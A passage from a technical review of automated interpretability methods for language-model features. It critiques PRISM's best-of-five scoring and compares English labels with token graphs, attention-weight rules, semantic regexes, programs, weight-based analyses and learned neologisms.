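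A simple label chosen with enough care can also beat a combination. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ordinary labels passed the causes test 85.6 percent of the time and the best combination 87.2 percent. The labels of Choi and colleagues, each picked from 25 candidates, passed 89.8 percent of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description may do well on this test because it gives the model that writes the test sentences more chances to include at least one activating token. One such token is enough, since the test counts only the strongest activation in a sentence.

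### The problem with scoring the best of five

PRISM gives the clearest numerical comparison of several descriptions with one, but its numbers are easy to misread. For each description, Gemini writes ten texts that contain the described concept. Kopf and colleagues run these and 1,000 unrelated control texts through the model and average the feature's activation over each text. Their main score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the share of the 10,000 pairs of one generated text and one control text in which the generated text has the higher average. A perfect description scores 1, and one unrelated to the feature should score about 0.5.

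A feature with five descriptions gets five scores. Kopf and colleagues report both the best and the average of the five, for about 60 features per model:

| Features described | Best of five | Average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
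| GPT-2 XL neurons, descriptions of randomly grouped sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 | – |
| GPT-2 XL neurons, descriptions of other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 | – |

The single descriptions for GPT-2 XL are OpenAI's labels from 2023. The others come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues and combine causes with effects.

On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scores 0.85 and OpenAI's single label scores 0.64, but PRISM had five chances at a high score and OpenAI's label had one. PRISM's five descriptions average 0.65, so one picked at random does about as well, on average, as OpenAI's label. Without the best one, the other four average only 0.60.

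The last two rows show how much the extra attempts raise the score. For the fifth row, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini describe groups of random sentences with random tokens marked, so the descriptions should have nothing to do with the neuron. They average 0.54, but the best of five scores 0.68, slightly above OpenAI's real labels.

Most of that increase is what one would expect from chance. With 10 generated texts and 1,000 controls, the AUC of a useless description varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

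√[(10 + 1,000 + 1) / (12 · 10 · 1,000)] ≈ 0.09

The best of five independent scores is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.61 here. With a mean of 0.54 instead of 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.65, not far from the 0.68 in the table. The calculation is only approximate because it assumes that the texts are independent and that no two have exactly the same average activation.

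PRISM's descriptions contain information about GPT-2 XL neurons, since they beat the random ones by 0.17 under the same best-of-five rule. This supports the claim that at least one of the five descriptions usually fits the neuron, which is more modest than what Kopf and colleagues claim. The score doesn't show that the neuron has five triggers or that the other four descriptions add anything.

On latents, the best of five descriptions only ties with the single description in GPT-2 small and scores slightly lower in Gemma 2. The test suits latents badly, so this is weak evidence that they have just one trigger each, although PRISM's descriptions of Gemma 2 latents were the most similar to one another of any model's. Suppose a latent is inactive on all 1,000 control texts and on four of the ten generated ones. The formula in the paper counts a pair only if the generated text activates the latent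 strictly more, so the score is 0.6. If ties counted as half, as they usually do, it would be 0.8. This may be why the average for Gemma 2 latents was 0.43, which is below chance.

Generated text is also a hard test for latents in general. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that many latents with an apparently clear meaning fail to activate on generated text that resembles the text that activates them. A description can therefore fit a latent's activating excerpts and still score poorly on generated text. So the results on latents neither support nor refute the view that a feature needs several descriptions.

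### What a fair comparison would need

Advocates of several descriptions mainly want to cover more of a feature's activations. PRISM's score can't measure this coverage, because it tests each description separately, and only for whether texts written from it activate the feature. If a feature had five triggers, a description that perfectly captured one of them would score 1 despite omitting the other four.

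An invented example shows the difference. Out of 10,000 tokens, a feature is active on 100, always at the same strength. Each of its five descriptions picks out 40 tokens, with no overlap. In the better case, 20 of every 40 are active tokens, so the five together find all 100. In the worse case, one description finds 20 active tokens and the other four find none. A reader who has all five predicts activity wherever any of them applies. The correlations with the real activations are:

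| | Best of five | Average of five | All five read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each finds a different fifth of the activations | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| One finds a fifth, four find nothing | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

A very good set of five descriptions can get the same best-of-five score as a nearly useless set with only one good description. A reader given the second set would do better with the good description alone. In PRISM's results for GPT-2 XL, the best score is well above the average, which suggests that sets of the second kind occur at least to some extent.

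A fair test would therefore give the simulator all the descriptions at once and score its predictions on ordinary text. The single-description method should get the same explainer, excerpts and number of attempts as the multi-description method. In PRISM's comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro read up to 100 excerpts per neuron, 20 for each description, while GPT-4 wrote OpenAI's labels from far fewer, so some of the difference in scores could be due to the explainer or the excerpts. If either method selects its best attempt, the selection should use different text from the final score.

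Researchers should also compare five short descriptions with one description of the same total length, written without sorting the excerpts first. Otherwise, the five could do better just because they contain more words, and one long sentence with a list in it might do equally well. None of these studies reports that comparison.

### How many parts, and how to read them

Kopf and colleagues always use five groups. They argue that this is easy for people to read and does little harm when a feature has only one trigger, because the five descriptions will then be similar. In one of their examples, nearly all of Gemini's descriptions mention units of time, so a person can see at once that they describe one concept.

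For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the five phrases describing a neuron were often almost as unlike one another as phrases describing different neurons. Many of the descriptions are probably wrong, since they score 0.52 on average, barely better than guessing, though the neurons could also be extremely polysemantic.

NeuronScope uses a clustering algorithm to determine how many parts each neuron has. It finds 4.5 to 5.5 parts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The difference might be real, or GPT-4o might have written longer and more varied explanations for the Llama neurons. We can't tell which from a count based on the wording of explanations. A more direct rule would be to keep a part only if leaving it out makes the predictions worse on new text. This would remove duplicates and false descriptions, and let the number vary by feature.

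Even a correct set of descriptions needs a rule for combining them. Treating them as alternatives, which seems natural, can give a badly wrong result. In one *NeuronScope* example, a neuron's original label is about towns such as Corvallis, Pullman and Stillwater in contexts that point to a university or a location. The new version has three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions or events, and any town in the world regardless of context. Read as alternatives, these reduce to "any town", because the third includes almost everything in the other two. The original label is longer but much more precise. Perhaps the three descriptions are meant as a scale, with "Rolla" giving the strongest activation, but a list of sentences doesn't make that clear. Semantic regexes, the formal notation in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), have fixed rules for combining parts.

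Several descriptions are easier to defend as an aid to searching. Someone looking for neurons related to legal clauses would find the neuron from the start of this section if it had a separate description for them, but would miss it if its only label were "instructions and rules". But more descriptions also mean more duplicates. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) draws attention to the reverse of polysemanticity, where one explanation fits many features. If every feature had five broad descriptions, a search would return even more features with matching descriptions.

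Computing time is also an obstacle, since PRISM takes about nine minutes per feature on one A100 GPU. At that rate, one GPU would need almost eight years to describe the 458,752 neurons that Choi and colleagues labelled. Researchers could use PRISM only for features whose short labels score badly, though some of those features have no pattern to find.

Kopf and colleagues concede that their descriptions may not capture some concepts at all. They mention complex syntactic structures, such as graphs, and algorithmic concepts whose underlying operation is hard to put into words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a similar worry about features that depend on position, since a list of promoted tokens is unlikely to reveal them.

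Some of these features can still be described in ordinary language. For example, a feature might be active inside the third level of nested brackets, whether in code, mathematics or legal citations. One short sentence describes it exactly, but a method that groups texts by subject would return "code", "mathematics" and "legal citations" and miss the brackets. That failure would come from the explainer. Adding descriptions fails for a different reason when a feature follows a rule that covers an unlimited number of cases and that nobody can state compactly in words. Each new description would then add another example, and a reader would still have to guess the next case.

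## The view that features should be described in a formal language

Some researchers would rather describe features in a formal language, as search patterns or computer programs, than in ordinary sentences. Fixed rules then determine what a description matches. With an ordinary label such as "legal clauses", two readers may disagree about whether it includes a cookie notice, and so predict different activations.

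Huang and colleagues argued for this in 2023, after an audit in which they treated OpenAI's labels as if they were already formal claims.

### A label as a set of strings

Huang and colleagues treat a label as a set of strings. The set for "years between 2000 and 2003" contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also less obvious strings such as "the year before 2002". The label is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no string outside it. The set is infinite, so a test can use only a finite part of it. Even this simple label is ambiguous, because "between" can include or exclude the end years.

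For the audit, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's measure. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each in a sentence. The label's precision was the share of these that activated the neuron. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

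Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when labels were paired with random neurons. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one test sentence and active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among the 300 neurons, those with higher OpenAI scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores, although all the OpenAI scores were in a narrow range near the top.

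Huang and colleagues use an example to show how a label can score so well and still be wrong. A neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The label's mistake affects OpenAI's score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts in the test. If a share p of all texts contain "2001", the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" appeared in one text out of 1,000, the label would get a perfect score about 99.5 percent of the time, even though half of what it predicts is false.

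This is a good argument for a better test, but it gives little support for describing features in a formal language. The description "year 2000 and 2001" is not vague, and a formal pattern that matched the same two strings would have received the same undeserved score.

The second part of the audit tested whether labels identify the neurons that a model uses for a task. In the paper's example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is", and the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with the value it has when the year is 2000. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now output 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities, and the researchers replaced the activations of whole groups of neurons at a time.

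On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked no better than choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did beat random choice, but they did far worse than choosing neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test inputs, so there were better neurons that the labels didn't help find. This failure, too, is hard to blame on English. Huang and colleagues found no task where replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer, so even an exact description of one neuron would not have identified a part that controls the model's behaviour by itself.

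### The argument from vagueness

Huang and colleagues object to English itself because they found the labels ambiguous. One label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. Another is "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items could be Italian food or pizza ingredients. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the words "related to". People can settle such questions by asking each other what they meant, but nobody can ask the author of an automatic label. Huang and colleagues consider restricting explainers to a clearer subset of English. They point out that people would need training to read it, and that researchers might as well use an existing formalism such as a programming language.

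Some of this vagueness comes from the explainer. GPT-4 could have written "periods at the ends of sentences", which is a clear English label. In other cases a vague label may be accurate. If a neuron's activation fades gradually from pizza to pasta to cheese, "pizza and related food items" describes it fairly well, while an expression with a sharp boundary would be more precise but inaccurate.

English can describe anything a formal language can, provided the description can be long enough, because people can read any formal expression out in words. The limit on what one sentence can express still matters when the formal description has a hundred clauses. For short descriptions, though, a formal language is useful only if it reduces the other two errors, which it might do by leading the explainer to a more exact description or by making the description harder to misread.

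### Patterns of tokens

The second benefit is clearest when a program can read the description. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, built descriptions of this kind out of exact tokens. Their method starts with texts that strongly activate a neuron and goes through four steps:

1. It finds the token with the highest activation and keeps only the shortest stretch of text before it that preserves at least half of that activation.
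2. It replaces each remaining token with padding to see which ones the activation depends on.
3. A small language model, DistilBERT, suggests substitutes for the important tokens, and the method keeps the new texts that still produce at least half the activation.
4. It stores each text as a path that runs backwards from the activating token through the required context, with wildcards where any token will do.

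Each path also stores the activation it produced, as a fraction of the neuron's maximum. The graph can therefore predict how strongly the neuron will activate, which most English labels don't do.

One neuron's graph has three unconnected parts, which match variations of a Dutch phrase, the English phrase "a fun, over the top" and a Swedish phrase. The graph separates these groups without anyone having to choose their number in advance.

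Foote and colleagues built graphs for every neuron in a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one modest graphics card. They chose a model whose design discourages polysemantic neurons. On held-out texts from the same strongly activating set, the graphs' average F1 score fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A baseline that remembered which tokens had activated the neuron before, and ignored context, scored 0.53 and 0.27. The graphs improve on this baseline, but neurons in later layers respond to ideas that many different words can express, and a list of tokens never covers all of them.

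The graphs are easy to search and compare. Foote and colleagues found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same graphs, including one pair from different layers whose graphs were identical. They also searched for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as the activating token, and found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens as long as they belong to a repeated sequence, such as "ab…ab". This neuron would have been harder to find among English labels, but it is much easier to describe in English. "A repeated sequence of tokens" covers every case, whereas the graph has to list the tokens one by one because its language cannot express "the same token as before".

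OpenAI later used an improved version of the method to evaluate sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether a latent had a simple description with both high precision and high recall. Precision was difficult to measure because checking for false predictions takes a great many tokens. Having GPT-4 simulate them all was too expensive, whereas running a token pattern takes almost no compute.

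It also removes one of the three sources of error, because a program applies the pattern exactly as written. Any remaining error comes either from the search for the pattern or from the limits of the pattern language. Those limits were severe, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only very simple patterns. They show one latent whose pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another whose pattern had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. The second latent might have an obvious meaning that no short list of tokens can express, so we can't infer from its score whether an English label would have worked. They report results for this method on GPT-2 small, although the paper is better known for an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

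### Rules taken from the model's weights

Both of these methods begin with texts that activate the feature. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, instead look for rules in the weights of the model. They study attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head's output at token t is

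yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ W_V xᵢ

where xᵢ is the internal state at token i, the matrix W_V determines what the head takes from it, and the weights aₜᵢ divide the head's attention among the tokens up to t. These weights are positive and add up to 1.

Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small. They already had a dictionary for the states that go into the heads. For an output latent with direction u, two numbers then describe what the input latents do:

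value(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attention(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ

Each d is the direction of an input latent, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that determine where the head attends. The value of k is high if attending to a token with latent k raises the output latent. The attention score is high if a current token with latent q makes the head attend to an earlier token with latent k. When both are high, they give a rule of the form "k, then later q, activates the feature". For one first-layer latent, the top rule is "If" followed at some distance by "then".

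A second type of rule describes what stops a feature from activating. One latent is normally active at the end of web addresses, when "com" comes after "://". It has a value of 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", but "com" attends more to "twitter" than to "://". Since the attention weights add up to 1, attention to "twitter" reduces the attention left for "://". In a simplified case with only these two earlier tokens, equally active, moving two-thirds of the attention to "twitter" would lower the weighted value from 0.119 to 0.035. So the latent responds to web addresses unless they contain "twitter". A third type of rule depends on how many times a token has appeared. For example, another first-layer latent tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times.

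An explainer given only activating excerpts is unlikely to find the exception for "twitter", because the excerpts leave out the web addresses that fail to activate the latent. Such exceptions seem to be common. Friedman and colleagues report that over a quarter of first-layer features have a suppressing input in one part of their paper and over a third in another, and that a majority have one when all layers are counted. Between 5 and 25 percent of texts that fit a feature's main rule also contained the suppressing input, and these texts had lower activations on average. In an experiment on the first layer, adding more copies of the suppressing word lowered the activation further. The effect is therefore a matter of degree, which makes "unless" a little too strong.

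Still, "the end of a web address, except one containing 'twitter'" is a short English label. Friedman and colleagues' gain came from examining the weights, and an explainer that wrote ordinary sentences could use the same information. The formal notation matters more when a feature has many rules. They found that around 100 of the "k, then later q" rules described most features well. A list that long is tedious to read, but a program can apply it. For a latent about cars, the list includes "vehicle" followed by "sober", "vehicle" followed by "cruise" and "truck" followed by "seat". The label "words about driving after a mention of a vehicle" is less exact but much easier to remember, and it may predict pairs that are missing from the list.

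The tests probably make the rules look more precise than they are. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues used the texts with the highest activations as positive cases and random inactive texts as negative ones, which they acknowledge in their appendix favours recall over precision. The rules also fit less well in later layers, where the inputs are latents and not just tokens. A rule there such as "latent 412, then latent 9,051" therefore still needs someone to describe latents 412 and 9,051.

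### Semantic regexes

Token patterns are exact but cannot refer to a category such as colours, which English can do, though it lets explainers be vague. *Semantic Regexes*, by Angie Boggust and colleagues at MIT and Apple, proposes a formal language as a compromise. The name comes from regular expressions, a standard notation that programmers use to find text patterns such as phone numbers. The researchers examined thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added parts to their language until it could describe them all.

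The language has three basic units:

- A symbol matches an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches "color".
- A lexeme matches the different forms of a word. `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches words connected by meaning. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

There are four ways to modify or combine them:

- A context limits a pattern to a subject. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".
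- In a sequence, one unit directly follows another. `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches "7 p.m."
- A vertical bar offers alternatives. `[:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]` matches either word.
- A question mark makes a unit optional. `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

The instructions for the explainer include an example that shows how the parts work together. The highlighted text is "30 years in" in the first of three excerpts, "ten months" and "3 years" in the second, and "1 month" in the third. No single string occurs in all of them, so a symbol won't do. "Months" and "years" are not forms of the same word, which rules out a lexeme. But all the phrases are lengths of time, so the explainer can write `[:field duration:]`. It then considers the surrounding text and finds that every excerpt is about prison. The final description is

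`@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])`

This matches "spent four years behind bars" but not "spent four years living in California". Without the context, it would match both, which would lower precision. With `[:symbol years:]` in place of the field, it would miss the ten months, which would lower recall. An explainer using the notation has to choose between these possibilities, but one writing in English can avoid the choice with a phrase like "related to prison time".

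### Accuracy compared with ordinary labels

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two kinds of English label, one from OpenAI's original method and a longer one from the method of Paulo and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all three kinds of description for 100 latents in each layer of GPT-2 small and of two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

These are the average scores for GPT-2 small. To measure clarity, a model writes new texts from the description, and the score is how reliably those texts activate the latent more than random texts do. Purity falls when the scoring model matches the description to excerpts that don't activate the latent. Faithfulness measures whether the description fits what GPT-2 small writes when researchers amplify the latent.

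| Measure | OpenAI-style label | Longer label | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

*Semantic Regexes* concludes that the new descriptions are as accurate as natural language, but the evidence is mixed. The researchers tested for non-inferiority, meaning that a method is worse than its rival by no more than a set margin, here 5 percent. Semantic regexes passed on clarity for all three dictionaries. They passed on detection only for GPT-2 small, and on responsiveness, another measure of whether descriptions match active excerpts, only for the larger Gemma dictionary. The paper reports no such result for fuzzing, purity or faithfulness. Across the three dictionaries, semantic regexes scored 0.12 to 0.19 lower than the longer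 labels on purity and 0.11 to 0.15 lower on faithfulness. In every dictionary, they scored higher than the OpenAI-style labels on clarity but lower on purity.

Low purity is a problem for a language whose main attraction is precision. The scoring model may have misread the notation, which it had learned from a short definition and a few examples, and Boggust and colleagues did see it make grammatical errors. They repeated the comparison on 520 latents with the more capable GPT-4o. Purity rose from 0.68 to 0.74 for semantic regexes and from 0.81 to 0.86 for the longer labels, so the gap hardly changed. This suggests that the scoring model's weakness does not fully explain the gap, though GPT-4o had no more training in the notation than the smaller model did.

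The two methods also differed in more than language. The explainer read 10 excerpts when writing a semantic regex and 20 when writing a longer label, and the rule for which tokens to highlight differed. A fairer test would also ask for English labels as short and specific as the regexes.

### Shorter and more consistent descriptions

The median semantic regex was 41 characters long, compared with 55 for the OpenAI-style labels and 139 for the longer labels. For a latent that is active on "54", the longer label includes "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events", while the semantic regex is `[:symbol 54:]`. But "the number 54" would have been just as short. Much of the difference in length probably comes from the instruction to use as few components as possible, which an explainer could also follow in English.

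A better argument for the notation is that it produces more consistent descriptions. Boggust and colleagues took five latents from each layer of GPT-2 small and generated five descriptions of each from different samples of activating text. Two semantic regexes for the same latent were identical 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent for the OpenAI-style labels and 0.0 percent for the longer ones. This consistency should help researchers find latents that have the same function. In Gemma, two latents from different layers are active on the word "Advertisement". Their English labels are "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but they have the same semantic regex.

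The figure of 0.0 percent exaggerates the difference, since two long labels can mean the same thing without matching word for word. Descriptions that match can also both be wrong. And if a language produces fewer distinct descriptions, different latents may get the same one, which would add to the collisions McCann found among English labels.

Fixed units also let researchers count the components in a description. Using 1,000 latents per layer, Boggust and colleagues found that the average number of components rises in later layers, and that fields become more common while lexemes become rarer. This agrees with the results for token graphs and attention rules, which both describe later layers less well. But a component count measures how hard a latent is to describe in this language. `[:field human rights legislation:]` counts as one component, although it expresses a far more complicated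 idea than a sequence of three exact words.

### What readers do with them

Huang and colleagues expected that a formal language would require specialised training. Boggust and colleagues tested this with 24 people from their own organisation who work with language models. Each participant read three semantic regexes and three of the longer English labels, each for a different latent. For each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that should not. The score was the latent's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss.

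Participants scored at least as well with the semantic regex as with the English label on nine of the 12 latents. Some of the English labels included unnecessary detail that misled them. A latent active on forms of "expected to" had a label that also mentioned anticipation and prediction. One participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, because it doesn't express anticipation, but it activated the latent strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, didn't include the misleading detail. Another participant read a label about hours "in the 'p.m.' format", took it to mean any time in the evening, and left out "p.m." Everyone who saw the semantic regex for that latent included it.

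This is encouraging evidence that people can read the notation. Participants asked more questions about the English labels. But the study is small, with about six readers for each version of a description. The researchers also chose latents for which both descriptions had detection scores above 0.75 and looked accurate when checked by hand. The study therefore tests only how well people understand good descriptions. It can't show how often a latent has an accurate semantic regex, and a random sample would include many latents for which neither format works.

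### What the notation leaves out

English did substantially better on two of the 12 latents. One of them is active on days of the week, mainly within full sentences. Many participants who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly. The English label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases with higher activations. A semantic regex either matches or doesn't, so it can't express activation strength. The excerpts given to the explainer also highlight only tokens above 30 percent of the latent's maximum, so its descriptions are unlikely to reflect weak activations.

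Other descriptions are too terse to be accurate. `[:field musician:]` describes a latent that is active on famous names such as Taylor Swift, but someone could reasonably expect it to be active on "guitarist". Huang and colleagues had the same problem with "pizza and related food items", though the notation was different. In the paper's examples, the field for "color" contains kinds of colour, such as "red", while the field for "run" contains words with similar meanings, such as "jog" and "sprint". The rules for combining units are fixed, but a person or a language model has to judge what counts as a member of a field or an example of a context.

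Mixed features also remain difficult to describe. The language can express a simple mixture, such as clothing and the name Ernest, with a vertical bar. For heavily mixed latents, the explainer sometimes produced a long string of alternatives, including "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow, all within the context "syntax". Boggust and colleagues suggest combining the notation with a method such as PRISM, which first separates the activating texts.

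Each of these formal languages lacks something that another one has, and ordinary English can express all of it at least roughly:

| Description | Basic units | Absence and counting | Activation strength | What applies it to new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | Exact tokens | No | A number for each path | A simple program |
| Attention rules | Input latents, or tokens in the first layer | Yes | Left out of the tests | The model's own input latents |
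| Semantic regexes | Strings, word forms and categories | No | No | A person or a language model |
| English sentence | Anything people have words for | Yes | Roughly, as in "strongest on" | A person or a language model |

For example, a semantic regex can't directly express the rule about web addresses that don't contain "twitter", because the language has no "not". It also can't directly express "if" followed at any distance by "then", because the units of a sequence must be next to each other. Designers could add these features, and Boggust and colleagues expect their language to grow, but every addition would make the language harder for people to learn and for explainers to use correctly.

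### Descriptions as programs

A general programming language already has "not", counting and numbers, which is presumably why Huang and colleagues suggested one. In their audit, they used small programs to check labels about spelling because GPT-3.5 was unreliable on them. It processes text as tokens rather than individual letters.

Code works best for features that depend on form. Take the earlier example of a feature that is active inside the third level of nested brackets. This program would describe it, where `text` is everything up to the current token:

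```
def activation(text):
    depth = text.count("(") - text.count(")")
    return 1 if depth == 3 else 0
```

Friedman and colleagues cite work showing that an attention head can compute this kind of difference between opening and closing brackets. If the feature became stronger with each level, the last line could return the depth instead of 1 or 0. Researchers could run the program on billions of tokens with little compute and find even rare false predictions.

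The advantage mostly disappears when a feature depends on meaning. A program for "colour words in a political context" needs some way to recognise politics. It could contain a long list of political words, which would have the same gaps as a token graph. Or it could use a language model to check whether the text is about politics, but then the program contains an English label and is vague in the same way. A semantic regex involves much the same compromise, since it combines formal syntax with English labels in a single line.

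A program that only records a feature's activations is also easy to mistake for a description of the feature. A table of every token that has activated the feature, with its full context and exact activation, is a valid program. It would make no errors on the texts used to build it but would be useless on any others. An explainer that writes code therefore needs a length limit, much like one that writes sentences. A strict limit may force the program to leave out the same exceptions as a short label, but if the limit is loose enough to include them all, a person may no longer be able to tell what the feature does by reading the program.

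## The view that no fixed description of a feature will do

Someone who describes a feature with a sentence, a semantic regex or a program expects the description to hold on every text. Some researchers doubt that any description can, for three reasons that people often confuse. First, a description of what activates a feature leaves out what the feature does, which depends on its connections to the rest of the model. Second, a feature may track something people have no word for. Third, a single feature may be the wrong thing to describe, because what matters is the model's whole internal state at one moment. Only the third claim, if true, would be a reason to stop labelling individual features.

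### Reading a latent's role from its connections

Two latents could be active on exactly the same tokens and still have different effects, because later layers use their directions differently. An explainer that reads activating excerpts would give both the same label. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore examines weights, the fixed numbers that a model learns in training, instead of the excerpts.

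Besides its dictionary direction v, each latent has a reading direction r, which determines which internal states activate it. Liu and Deng compare these with four parts of the model:

- They compare r with the embedding of every token, which is the vector the model starts from when it reads that token. This shows which input tokens should activate the latent.
- They compare v with the model's output matrix to find the tokens that the latent promotes, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did.
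- They pass v through the query matrix of each attention head in the next layer, which shows how the latent changes what the current token looks for in earlier text.
- They pass v through the key matrix of the same heads, which shows how much the latent attracts attention from later tokens.

For any pair of latents, the last two calculations combine into an attention score much like the one that Friedman and colleagues used.

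Liu and Deng counted the latents with a clear meaning by examining the ten tokens that each latent promotes most. They checked whether these tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and whether the latent's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. A latent that promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" passes all three tests. Averaged over layers, roughly a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 and a fifth of those in Llama 3.1 8B also pass all three.

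These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one reference layer, so half of that layer's latents fail each test by design. If the three tests were unrelated, an eighth of the layer would pass, and if they always agreed, half would. Moving the cutoffs changes the averages a great deal:

| Cutoffs | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
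| Looser (25th percentile) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| As published (50th percentile) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Stricter (75th percentile) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

A latent that promotes "red", "blue" and "green" also fails the spelling test, though a short label would describe it well. So latents that fail the test are not necessarily hard to label.

Liu and Deng then took individual latents that had passed the tests, set them to zero on texts that strongly activate them, and measured the change in the model's score for the token that each latent promotes most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparison latents of similar size that had failed the tests, it was between 0.02 and 0.13. The weights therefore predict a real effect, but the comparison favours the passing latents, because the measured token was always the one that the passing latent promotes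 most, and there was no particular reason to expect the comparison latent to affect it.

Other latents mainly steer attention. Some make a token attend almost entirely to a few targets, and some attract attention from many other tokens. When Liu and Deng removed such latents, attention typically changed at least nine times as much as when they removed comparison latents. In the Gemma models, latents that failed the token tests tended to have larger roles in attention. Neither activating excerpts nor a list of promoted tokens would reveal a latent's role in attention. The method for finding these latents is rather artificial, though, because it lets every latent in the dictionary compete for attention at once, when only a small fraction of them are active on any real text.

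A neuron's weights are not a sufficient description either. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that, in a small model, a neuron's output weights alone can only narrow what it writes to about a seventh of the vocabulary. Knowing when the neuron is active matters about as much as knowing its weights.

None of this rules out a fixed description, since the weights are the same for every text. "When active, makes the next layer attend to an earlier opening bracket" would be a short and complete description of an imagined latent. If the effect also depended on which latents were active on earlier tokens, a full description would need a list of those latents, much like the hundred or so rules that Friedman and colleagues found for their attention features. So the argument from connections supports longer descriptions that include effects, but not the view that no fixed description will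 do.

### New words for machine concepts

A longer description may not help if the right words don't exist. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and models divide the world into different concepts. For example, the Go program AlphaGo made a move in 2016 that surprised top players, and the general idea behind it is still unclear. In chess, researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts.

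Hewitt and colleagues propose giving each such concept a new word. People could then refer to the concept briefly and combine the word with others. A new word would also discourage them from assuming they already know the concept. For example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activations roughly matched positive and negative sentiment. A made-up name would remind researchers that what the neuron tracks probably differs from sentiment as people understand it.

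Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept. Their argument is about length, which makes it relevant to one-sentence labels. But a new word shortens the label without reducing what the reader has to learn. Someone who reads that a latent is "active on blorps" still needs a definition of "blorp" or a lot of examples. A new word is therefore useful for a concept that comes up often, but not for a latent that nobody will mention again.

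One way to teach a model a new word is to add a token to its vocabulary, use it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer", and train only that token's embedding on examples of responses that fit the word and responses that don't. In one experiment, the word stood for responses that the model Gemma itself rates as good. Gemma gave its answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for extremely "good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. The difference is small, though Gemma was strongly inclined to rate everything 4.

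A later paper tests whether a model can explain its new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma 3 4B words for seven behaviours, such as flattering the user. They asked the model what each word meant, and then put its answer into the prompt in place of the word. The percentages show how far each version moved the model from its default behaviour to that of the training examples:

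| Behaviour | New word | Gemma's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
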